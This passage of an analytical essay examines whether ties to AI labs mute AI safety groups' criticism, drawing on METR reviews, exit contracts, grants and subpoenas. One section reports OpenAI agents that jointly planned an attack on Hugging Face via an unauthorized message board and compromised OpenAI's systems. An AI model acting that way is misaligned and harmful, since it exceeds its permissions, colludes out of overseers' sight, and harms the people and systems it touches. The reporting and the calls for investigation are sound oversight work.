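| MIRI (Yudkowsky's post) | Indirect: past grants from Coefficient Giving | Says the policy was always empty | Harsh | Nothing | That people learn to expect this | Within five weeks |

One person did the coding, in a single reading, and knew who had written what. The coding doesn't always distinguish what a group did not say from what it was not quoted as saying, which matters for METR and AI Now.

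Among the longer responses, the one from the group with an indirect tie to Anthropic is clearly milder, which fits the muting hypothesis. But Williams and Freund also made more requests of Anthropic than Mowshowitz did, and a group trying to please the company might have made fewer. Their requests are fairly small, though, and they describe some as "relatively low-cost".

Habryka's response shows why it helps to code severity and demands separately. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, accepting more of its case than Mowshowitz did. But he also said Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking its word, stop building more powerful models, and campaign for a pause. A coder who recorded only whether he supported the revision would classify him as friendly to Anthropic, even though he is one of its sharper critics.

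Some outsiders were more positive about the change than anyone in the table. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) wrote that voluntary slowdowns no longer made sense and that racing was now the right move. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee, publicly endorsed only the first point. Opinion was so divided that a sample of five can't show whether ties had any effect.

The timing may also have helped Anthropic. It changed the policy during a public dispute with the Pentagon, and even Mowshowitz credited it with standing up for its beliefs in that dispute. A group that softened its criticism that week may have been reluctant to attack a company it thought was under unfair pressure.

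A limited search found no statement on the policy change from The Midas Project, PauseAI or MIRI as an organization, three of the groups most likely to condemn it. They may still have responded on social media, in a podcast or in an email to supporters. The table also leaves out groups tied to the labs, such as Apollo, Redwood and FAR AI, so it can't show whether any of them kept quiet.

### METR's review of the first Risk Report

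METR was much harsher ten weeks later. On May 8, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The main evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

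METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR wrote a second version of the review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions and told readers to rely on the original. If it had mainly wanted to protect its relationship with Anthropic, it could have published only the second. This is good evidence that an organization can depend on a lab for access and still find serious fault with its work.

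METR's tie to Anthropic may have affected its review. Cochrane found that conflicts of interest in medical reviews were associated with more favorable conclusions, and METR's overall conclusion did favor Anthropic. The evidence METR cites could easily justify that conclusion, but no group without a tie to Anthropic can fully check it, because METR relied partly on documents that Anthropic hadn't made public. In this kind of work, any reviewer who can see the evidence is tied to the lab by that access.

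### The summer incidents

METR doesn't take payment for work like its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but its *Featured Research* page discloses that METR accepts free use of the labs' models.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of an incident that lasted about two months and let the investigators read the agents' logs only in its offices. The investigators stayed until ten at night, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, said they learned some of the most important facts on the last of their six days there.

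The investigation OpenAI invited still embarrassed the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is 91 pages long and describes how the agents planned the attack together on an unauthorized message board. It was less restrained than the account OpenAI released at the same time. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) was astonished by METR's report but found OpenAI's account disappointing and lacking in "self-reflection".

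OpenAI probably had more influence over what METR could study than over how METR described it. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, and that its own investigation had focused mostly on July 7 to 13. The agents had also seriously compromised OpenAI's own computer systems, and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought this was probably more important than the part METR examined. He said the investigation covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts".

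His remark is one of the clearest examples of a group with ties to a lab criticizing an arrangement it benefits from. Redwood's chief scientist had just worked on the investigation, and Redwood would presumably like to be invited again.

In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticized the restrictions, suggesting that the company may have limited the audit and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. A count of critical statements would correctly include METR's report as severe criticism of OpenAI, but it would omit the questions that OpenAI's terms kept the investigators from answering.

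### What each group asked for

Groups that weren't part of the investigation also criticized OpenAI, often sooner. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't meet OpenAI's own definition of a critical risk, "OpenAI needs to say much more" (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, July 25, 2026).

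Other groups wanted the government to act. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) is a July 31 letter in which public interest groups asked Congress to investigate and to consider stronger legal safeguards. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that dozens of groups signed. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a separate coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, complained that companies like OpenAI faced "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief scientist, argued that if inspectors can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems,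 AI companies can give them access too.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but then accepted six days at OpenAI.

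These are demanding requests, but METR addressed them to the companies, while the coalitions asked the government to step in. METR may have done this because it needed to stay on good terms with the labs, or because it is a technical organization explaining how to do the kind of work it specializes in. Its willingness to accept much less than it had asked for is easier to attribute to its tie to the labs, since OpenAI could have offered nothing. But a group without such a tie would have had no better way to get access, and refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account.

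Anthropic's incidents drew much less comment. The Indian Express mentions them in passing and describes them as smaller in scale. METR, however, raised them when it called for independent investigations, noting that Anthropic had reported similar behavior. METR's survey of 44 incidents earlier in the year also covered agents from several major developers. No joint letter about Anthropic's incidents is known.

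The size of the OpenAI incident seems to explain the focus on OpenAI better than favoritism toward Anthropic does, even though much of the field's money comes from people connected to Anthropic. Public Citizen's coalition also focused on OpenAI, and it consisted largely of general public interest groups, not AI safety organizations that depend on Anthropic's investors. Groups with and without ties to Anthropic therefore seem to have concentrated on the larger incident. A researcher could check this by classifying the funders of everyone who signed the two letters, then looking for anything the same groups published about Anthropic that summer.

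### Whether tied groups held back

The tied groups that responded to these events did criticize the labs. METR published adverse findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI within four months, and Redwood's chief executive criticized the limits on an investigation his staff had joined. This is strong evidence that depending on a lab does not immediately stop a group from criticizing it. The evidence is weaker for groups with less standing than METR, because METR's withdrawal from testing would itself embarrass a lab.

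The evidence on tone is mixed. METR and GovAI were milder about the policy change than Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky were, and did not accuse Anthropic outright of breaking a promise. METR supplied some of the most damaging facts about OpenAI in the summer incidents, but most of the condemnation came from others. Organizations with access may be blunt about evidence and more reserved about the companies' motives and honesty. This reserve would be a form of muting if they privately hold harsher views, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

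METR has provided the most direct evidence that ties have some effect. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced how it designed the project. For example, it offered participating companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without a public announcement. The need for good relationships also affected some smaller judgment calls. METR allowed companies to remove some interesting details that supported its main claims, and it didn't always tell readers where. It said it sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and didn't ask for their approval.

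This shows that METR's relationship with the labs changed what the public got to read in at least one project, even though METR has unusually strict rules about taking the labs' money. It is not an admission that METR withheld a criticism, because the details it cut supported claims that stayed in the report.

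## Contracts, funding decisions and first-hand accounts

Contracts that forbid criticism, and admissions from people who held it back, are more direct evidence of muted criticism than any comparison of public statements, because they can show why someone stayed silent. One genuine case is enough to establish that ties can mute criticism. But such cases can't show how often this happens, and neither can the corporate cases from other fields.

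The text of a contract is hard to dispute. When people say they held back criticism, their accounts depend on memory and candor, but nobody else knows what they would have said. Claims about a funder's motives are much weaker, because most people who make them weren't present when the funder made its decision.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it (quoted in Willison 2024). Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were likely worth millions of dollars.

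*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Signers agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The quoted text makes no exception for true statements. Another clause made signers liable for all damages that a breach might cause OpenAI.

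The post also said the agreement forbade anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include working on regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and the post acknowledged that he might be right. On his reading, someone who had signed could still test OpenAI's models or help draft a bill, but would take a legal risk by publishing a harsh opinion of the company.

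The agreement bound individuals rather than the organizations they later joined, but it matters here because so many people move from labs to safety groups. The post estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, and it found some of them working in evaluation and policy, including at Apollo Research and the British and American AI safety institutes. The list, however, was of people who had left OpenAI, and its compilers often didn't know who had signed. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had signed, but the compilers removed METR's Chris Painter from the list after he reported that he hadn't.

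The agreement was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who was legally barred from voicing them. A researcher counting criticisms in 2023 would have recorded both as silent.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox story. It told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release people from existing ones, except where the clause bound both sides. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then, according to NBC Los Angeles.

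The releases were less consistent and less clear than OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI told some people that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. It told at least one other person only that it was lifting the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses, so that person still could not mention that the agreement existed. The person said nothing publicly until OpenAI's human resources department gave permission. Barnes was unsure whether her release was legally valid, because it came by email and the contract required both parties to sign any change. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

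### Anthropic's separation agreements

Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement terms. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, worked there for six months and left in mid-2022. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he published the clauses he had signed. Each side agreed not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, which would rule out even true criticism. The exceptions covered whistleblowing protected by British law, reports of crimes or regulatory breaches, and cooperation with investigations. Both sides also had to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential.

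This was similar to what OpenAI had barred, but Nanda was under much less pressure to sign. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it had never tied such terms to vested equity, that it had begun removing them from its standard agreements that June, and that it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. It also said that some past agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. Nanda's agreement explicitly barred him from doing so. Anthropic agreed to release him from both clauses when he asked.

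Nanda's release gives a rare view of the criticism a contract had prevented, and in his case there was little. He described himself as "broadly a fan of Anthropic" and said he had encouraged friends to take safety jobs there. His main criticism was that the company seemed willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race between labs without explaining its position clearly enough in public. That is a serious complaint, but many people in AI safety make it. A contract can therefore restrict someone's speech without suppressing much criticism. However, Nanda also said he would seriously consider working at Anthropic again, which is itself a mild tie, and people with harsher views may have been less willing to come forward.

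### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI restricted what Epoch could say, but not its criticism of OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. The connection became public in December, when OpenAI introduced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved slightly more than 25% of the problems.

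Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and the solutions to all but the 50 that Epoch was setting aside for independent testing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch.

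Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding to anyone. But Epoch says the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, and it admits that many of them never learned this. OpenAI's terms explain why the public didn't know about the sponsor, but Epoch bears more of the responsibility for the contributors who weren't told.

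Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for even harder problems.

The published terms did not stop Epoch from criticizing OpenAI or reporting that its models had done badly. But the contract kept the tie secret, which creates a different problem for research on whether ties to labs mute criticism. Anyone who classified organizations by their disclosed funding in November 2024 would have missed OpenAI's money. If hidden ties do mute criticism, counting tied organizations as untied makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

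METR accepted a different kind of restriction for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see confidential evidence. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company has an obvious reason to approve only the less embarrassing evidence, and a conclusion is less persuasive without the evidence behind it.

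*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests a partial remedy for secret contract terms. Some internet companies used to state publicly that they had never received a secret government order for customer data, so that they could alert readers to such an order by removing the statement, without breaking the law. The post similarly asked former OpenAI employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. Safety organizations could likewise state each year that no contract limits what they may say about any lab, and list any exceptions.

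### People who say they held back

Among heads of safety organizations, Barnes has given the clearest first-hand account of withholding criticism. Soon after OpenAI emailed her about her release, she wrote in reply to the post that many researchers and lab employees, including her, had "felt restricted from honestly sharing their criticisms of labs" with more than a few trusted people.

She didn't think the exit agreement was the main reason. She had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she couldn't recall the threat of financial penalties affecting her decisions. She had also sold her OpenAI shares the previous year to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She wrote that the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she signed so that labs would trust her with confidential information. This suggests the agreement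 influenced her more because she needed access than because of the legal threat.

Barnes named three larger pressures:

- Confidentiality agreements rule out criticism based on anything a person saw inside a lab.
- Labs have informal power over critics. They can become less keen to collaborate, apply confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
- Many people want to be researchers or neutral experts and don't want to become an advocacy group.

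The labs' informal power fits the muting hypothesis best, because the critic holds back for fear of what the lab will do. Confidentiality is harder to classify, because the tie that restricts what someone can say about a lab also gave them the information. An organization could want to look neutral without having any tie to a lab, and METR might give that sort of reason for staying out of the debates over bills.

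This is strong evidence that people at safety organizations sometimes hold back, but Barnes doesn't say which criticisms she withheld or how much each pressure mattered. She worked at OpenAI before founding METR, so some of what she describes may date from her time as an employee. Her comment also predates the harsh findings about Anthropic and OpenAI that METR published in 2026. Either METR has become freer to criticize labs since then, or an organization can publish severe criticism and still withhold some.

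We also can't tell from one account how many other leaders held back criticism. If a leader who holds back has a 2% chance of ever saying so in public, we would expect one admission for every 50 such leaders, but if the chance is 20%, we would expect one for every five.

Barnes liked an idea she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark some of its public statements as open to staff comment, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone could see. She thought a promise to pause development at a certain capability level would be an excellent candidate. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise when she wrote, and the company dropped it in February 2026. If employees had been able to annotate the promise, outsiders might have learned years earlier how many employees considered it binding.

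Denials are harder to find. One commenter on the post argued that a contract would change little, because people who lead evaluation or policy work already avoid disparaging AI companies so as not to seem partisan. The commenter was guessing about other people, however, and later admitted to having put this too strongly. Nanda comes closest to a first-hand denial, but he was describing his time at a lab. No head of a safety organization tied to a lab is known to have said on the record that the tie never affected what the organization published.

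A comment under Nanda's post provides weaker evidence. The commenter reported hearing from surprisingly many people at the best AI policy organizations that Anthropic's policy work was "mostly anti-helpful". If those people weren't saying so publicly, this would be a good example of muted criticism. But the commenter named nobody and may have heard from an unrepresentative group.

Another commenter in the thread offered a more innocent explanation for silence. Technical researchers may feel vaguely disappointed by Anthropic's conduct on policy, then decide that policy is complicated and leave it to the company's specialists. Nanda gave a similar answer when asked about it, saying that policy wasn't his area and that he had little confidence in what he had heard. Someone who stays quiet for this reason isn't afraid of losing anything, although being friendly with people at the company may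 make it easier to trust them.

### Accusations about grants

In March 2026, Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, had publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The article includes a statement from Coefficient about its work with other donors, but no reply to Elmore's accusation.

Elmore knows whether her organization received a grant, but she can only infer the funder's reasons. Her inference is plausible, since PauseAI US wants to stop the kind of work Anthropic does and Coefficient has unusually close links to Anthropic. But a funder with no such links might also turn the group down because it doubts that protests work or thinks a pause is the wrong goal. In 2024, Muehlhauser described a reluctance to back specific measures, which could also explain the decision, since a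 pause is a very specific measure.

PauseAI US was also disappointed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hostility to the group's goal is unlikely to explain that outcome, since two of the fund's 2025 evaluators run MIRI. Elmore's charge against Coefficient may still be true, but a funding refusal alone is poor evidence that a funder wants to protect Anthropic.

The broader rumor is that Open Philanthropy avoided funding AI advocacy so as to stay on good terms with the labs. A forum commenter repeated it and found it believable, but named no source, grant or date. The rumor can't be true of all advocacy, because several Open Philanthropy grantees endorsed SB 1047, but it could still be true of particular decisions.

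The same commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy had once given MIRI only a third of the full amount and had openly said this was for signaling reasons, meaning concern about the message a larger grant would send. If accurate, this would be better evidence, because a grant record or an email could confirm it. Even then, the concern might have been about MIRI's reputation rather than the labs. The commenter also complained that Open Philanthropy often didn't explain its decisions even to its grantees. Applicants who don't get an explanation will come up with their own, without having seen the applications theirs competed with.

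Some versions of the accusation are impossible to test. Another forum user asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy's plan was anything other than helping Anthropic win the AI race. When someone listed its grants to Redwood, MATS and other safety groups, the user replied that many MATS trainees go on to work at Anthropic and that most safety projects help Anthropic more than its rivals. If nearly all safety work counts as help for Anthropic, grants to safety groups can't be evidence against the accusation.

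Even if Elmore is right, she has described selection rather than muting, since PauseAI US went on to criticize both the labs and the funder. Her charge would be relevant to muting if other groups believed it and softened their criticism to protect their grants. The written assessments of declined applications would be the best evidence of Coefficient's motives, and Coefficient could show them to an outside reviewer without publishing them.

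### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026, and another $20 million on July 21. According to its July announcement (2026), both gifts pay only for public education and policy work, and the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. Transformer describes Public First Action as backing candidates who support AI safety regulation, so it presumably pays for that with other money. The restriction may have little practical effect, because $40 million for education can free up other donations for campaigns.

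Neither announcement mentions a limit on criticizing Anthropic, but announcements leave out much of what a grant agreement contains. Even without a written rule, a group would likely know that criticizing its donor could endanger the next gift.

The terms matter less than the agenda. Anthropic's February announcement (2026) lists the policies that the group would promote:

- transparency requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models;
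- a federal framework for governing AI, and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at the nearest serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks developed with AI.

Anthropic says these policies would bring "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That seems right, and its July announcement went further, saying governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Because donor and recipient agree on these policies, the group's support for them can't show whether it is muting its criticism of Anthropic, just as endorsements of SB 53 couldn't. The list doesn't include a pause in frontier development, which many of Anthropic's harshest critics want.

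Comparing the group's statements before and after the first gift wouldn't help much either, because Public First Action was new in February 2026 and had little earlier record. It would be more useful to compare its responses to that summer's incidents at OpenAI and at Anthropic, taking into account that OpenAI's were larger.

### What criticism costs groups without ties

Organizations without ties to a lab can also face consequences for criticizing it. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, and OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him. The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

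 Not all of them were AI safety groups. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had criticized OpenAI over its obligations as a charity.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, received two subpoenas in early August, one for the organization and one addressed to him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Encode was then campaigning for SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI asked for a list of every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to, and for every text message and document about OpenAI's restructuring (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*).

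OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he argued Encode had sided with Elon Musk early in the dispute and said having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

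His explanation is more convincing for Encode than for The Midas Project, which says it has never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Asking for a list of the congressional offices a group has met also seems a roundabout way to find out who funds it. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas did harm. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover his organization after news coverage of the case, which he thought could constrain its speech as effectively as intimidation.

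Calvin and Johnston both publicized their subpoenas, and this led to more criticism of OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler was glad that Calvin had spoken up and suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the tactic. But if a small group had seen what happened and quietly dropped a planned report, that decision wouldn't have appeared in the news.

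Fear of legal trouble may keep untied groups from speaking freely too, which complicates every comparison between tied and untied groups. As an invented example, suppose both kinds of group would criticize OpenAI on 60% of opportunities if they faced no consequences. Ties reduce the rate to 40% for tied groups, and fear of legal trouble reduces it to 50% for untied groups. The comparison would show a gap of 10 percentage points, although the true effect of the ties is 20.

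The same critics may soon have reason to seek money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is becoming one of the field's larger funders. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation. A small organization deciding whether to criticize OpenAI now has to consider that it might lose a grant or be drawn into a lawsuit.

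## Whether differences in strategy explain who criticizes

Groups with ties to a lab may criticize it less because they use a different strategy to change it. Some groups follow an inside strategy, working with labs and officials, often in private, while others follow an outside strategy of public pressure, such as campaigns, protests and statements to the press. If most tied groups follow an inside strategy, they will publish less criticism than untied groups even if none of them fears losing money or access.

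### The case for working quietly

Muehlhauser has argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI comes from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, some technical research and the labs' own safety policies. He considers public argument a small part of the work, but he supports loud warnings. He says he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it under conditions close to today's. He wants people who are surer of this than he is to say so often and in public, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest barrier.

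One of his examples is weaker now because Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its safety policy in 2026. Export controls are a stronger example, but a group can press officials for them without any tie to a lab. His argument therefore supports working in private more than it supports having ties to labs.

Karnofsky made a related case in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, after he had joined Anthropic. He compared AI safety with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many animal advocates were trying to turn individuals vegan or hoping to ban factory farming. Groups that Open Philanthropy funded instead asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly, and he estimated that about half of the pledges, perhaps more, had held. He thinks AI labs could take many similar measures that would make the world safer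 but "don't make them lose the race". Someone has to work out what those measures are, he argued, and that is easier for people who know how labs operate. He also said that only government policy could reduce the risk to a low level.

The comparison with the egg campaign doesn't support working quietly, though. By Karnofsky's own account, companies signed because a few protesters turned up and they disliked the bad publicity. A safety group that copied that campaign would publicly criticize a lab until it adopted some undemanding measure. How much a group asks for and how publicly it asks are separate choices, and the labels "inside" and "outside" tend to obscure the difference.

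In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Redwood's chief executive, Shlegeris, divides people worried about AI into radicals, who campaign for burdensome restrictions, and moderates like himself, who look for measures easy enough that labs might adopt them. He thinks working with lab staff keeps moderates better informed and more careful, because the staff notice a weak argument at once, whereas radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and have little time.

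He also writes that he can say most of his harshest things privately, to the people who need to hear them. This fits the strategy explanation, because the criticism exists but goes to a different audience. His essay still describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", partly out of greed, but it doesn't direct that charge at any particular company, which makes it easier to say.

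Shlegeris concedes that moderates end up too friendly to AI companies. He attributes the rest of the difference between moderates and radicals mostly to specialization and honest disagreement about which measures work. He works as a moderate because he and Redwood are good at it, but he is enthusiastic about many radical projects.

The double comparison can test part of the strategy explanation, because a group that generally prefers quiet work should be about equally reserved toward every lab. But a group might have decided to quietly influence just one lab, and the comparison can't distinguish that strategy from muting.

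### How ties could shape the strategy

Critics reply that a group's ties to labs affect which strategy it chooses. Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), he argues that evaluators such as METR and Apollo have settled on work that labs can tolerate. He thinks testing a model for dangerous abilities only makes sense if a law stops the lab from releasing a model that fails. He says no such law exists, and that evaluations have drawn people and money away from campaigning for one.

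Alfour reports that insiders told him they would lose access if they said anything publicly against the labs. He doesn't name them, and the claim can't be literally true of METR, given its adverse findings about Anthropic and OpenAI. He also has a stake in the argument, since he recommends ControlAI to people considering funding evaluations.

Readers of the essay reasonably objected that an evaluator could want binding rules and still spend all its time on tests, because lawmakers can more easily require outside testing if organizations already know how to do it. Such an evaluator would have chosen an inside strategy to get what the outside groups want.

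To support his claim that evaluators avoid the main issue, Alfour searched three of their websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for the UK's AI Security Institute, one for Apollo and two for METR. This is a crude measure, because a group can discuss catastrophic risks without using that word. Taxpayers fund the British institute, so private donors can't explain its reticence. But it needs the labs' cooperation, and government bodies have their own reasons to write blandly.

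ControlAI's experience suggests that blunt advocacy may be more practical than inside groups assumed. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour says the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 of them backed its campaign. These are the group's own figures, and backing a campaign falls far short of passing a law. But if talking plainly to politicians was always this feasible, well-funded groups may have held back because they misjudged the politics, or because their ties to the labs made a quieter approach more attractive.

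A group's strategy can also lead it to form ties with a lab. A commenter on *Have we already lost*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that most of the worrying behaviors don't appear in small models, so technical research without a frontier model is possible but much harder. A group like Redwood may have sought access because of the research it had already chosen. The same discussion suggested that closeness to a lab matters much less for policy work. Policy groups' ties are therefore harder to explain as something their work requires, so these groups are better subjects than evaluators for a study of whether ties mute criticism.

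Karnofsky has said plainly that his tie to Anthropic made working there more attractive to him. He told Wiblin that much of what nonprofits offer is neutrality, and that he would lack it wherever he worked because he is married to Anthropic's president. He reasoned that he would face many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic anyway, so it made sense to go there. He is only one person, his tie is unusually strong, and he also believes in the company's approach.

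A tie to a lab can influence what people choose to work on, even if nobody censors what they write. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said the company's review of staff papers, which mostly concerned how a paper would look, "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take" on. Labs have far more control over their staff than over an outside nonprofit, but a nonprofit could also avoid topics it expects to cause trouble.

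Donors sometimes set a group's strategy through the terms of a gift. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action as money for candidates, although the terms rule out that use. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that the line between education and campaigning is blurry. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needs leaders like one of its congressmen and telling voters to call him, which may not count as political activity under tax rules. Transformer still considers the restriction severe, because the group faces a well-funded rival that can attack candidates directly. Anthropic's terms pushed the group toward education rather than election work, whatever their effect on its criticism of Anthropic.

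### An invented example

Suppose there are 20 tied groups and 20 untied ones. Sixteen of the tied groups follow an inside strategy and four follow an outside one, while the untied groups have the reverse split. In both sets, 25% of inside groups and 75% of outside groups publicly criticize a lab during the year.

| | Inside groups that criticize | Outside groups that criticize | All groups that criticize |
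|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 4 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Untied | 1 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Tied groups criticize 30 percentage points less often overall. But among inside groups, tied and untied groups are equally likely to criticize, and the same is true among outside groups. A researcher who compared only groups with the same strategy might therefore conclude that ties don't matter.

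That conclusion would be right if the tied groups would have chosen the same strategies without their ties. But suppose that without ties they would have split evenly, with ten inside and ten outside. On average, 2.5 inside groups and 7.5 outside groups would then have criticized the labs, or 50% of the total. In that case, the ties lowered the rate from 50% to 35% by moving six groups from outside to inside work. The remaining 15 points of the gap come from selection, because even without ties, these groups would have done more inside work than the untied groups.

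In general, if a share *p* of the groups follows an inside strategy, the overall rate of criticism is

0.25*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*) = 0.75 − 0.5*p*

so every 10-point rise in the inside share lowers criticism by 5 points. The observed figures are the same whatever the tied groups would have done without ties:

| Inside share of the tied groups if they had no ties | Their rate of criticism without ties | Effect of the ties |
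|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | None |
| 50% | 50% | 15 points lower |
| 20% | 65% | 30 points lower |

When a tie changes a group's strategy and the strategy changes how much the group criticizes, statisticians call the strategy a mediator. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it, which in this example is all of it. If the strategy came first and led to the tie, it is a confounder, and adjusting for it is correct. Researchers should therefore adjust for the strategy each group had before the tie, not the one it has now.

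Adjusting for current strategy can also hide muting among inside groups. Tied inside groups might distrust the labs and do inside work only because a grant pays for it, while untied ones do it because they trust the labs. Without muting, the tied groups would then criticize the labs more. If fear of losing the grant made them hold back, they might criticize only as often as the untied groups, and the comparison would again show no difference.

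### Real groups by strategy and tie

The table sorts some of the organizations in this field by their main activity.

| Main activity | Groups with a tie | Groups with no known tie |
|---|---|---|
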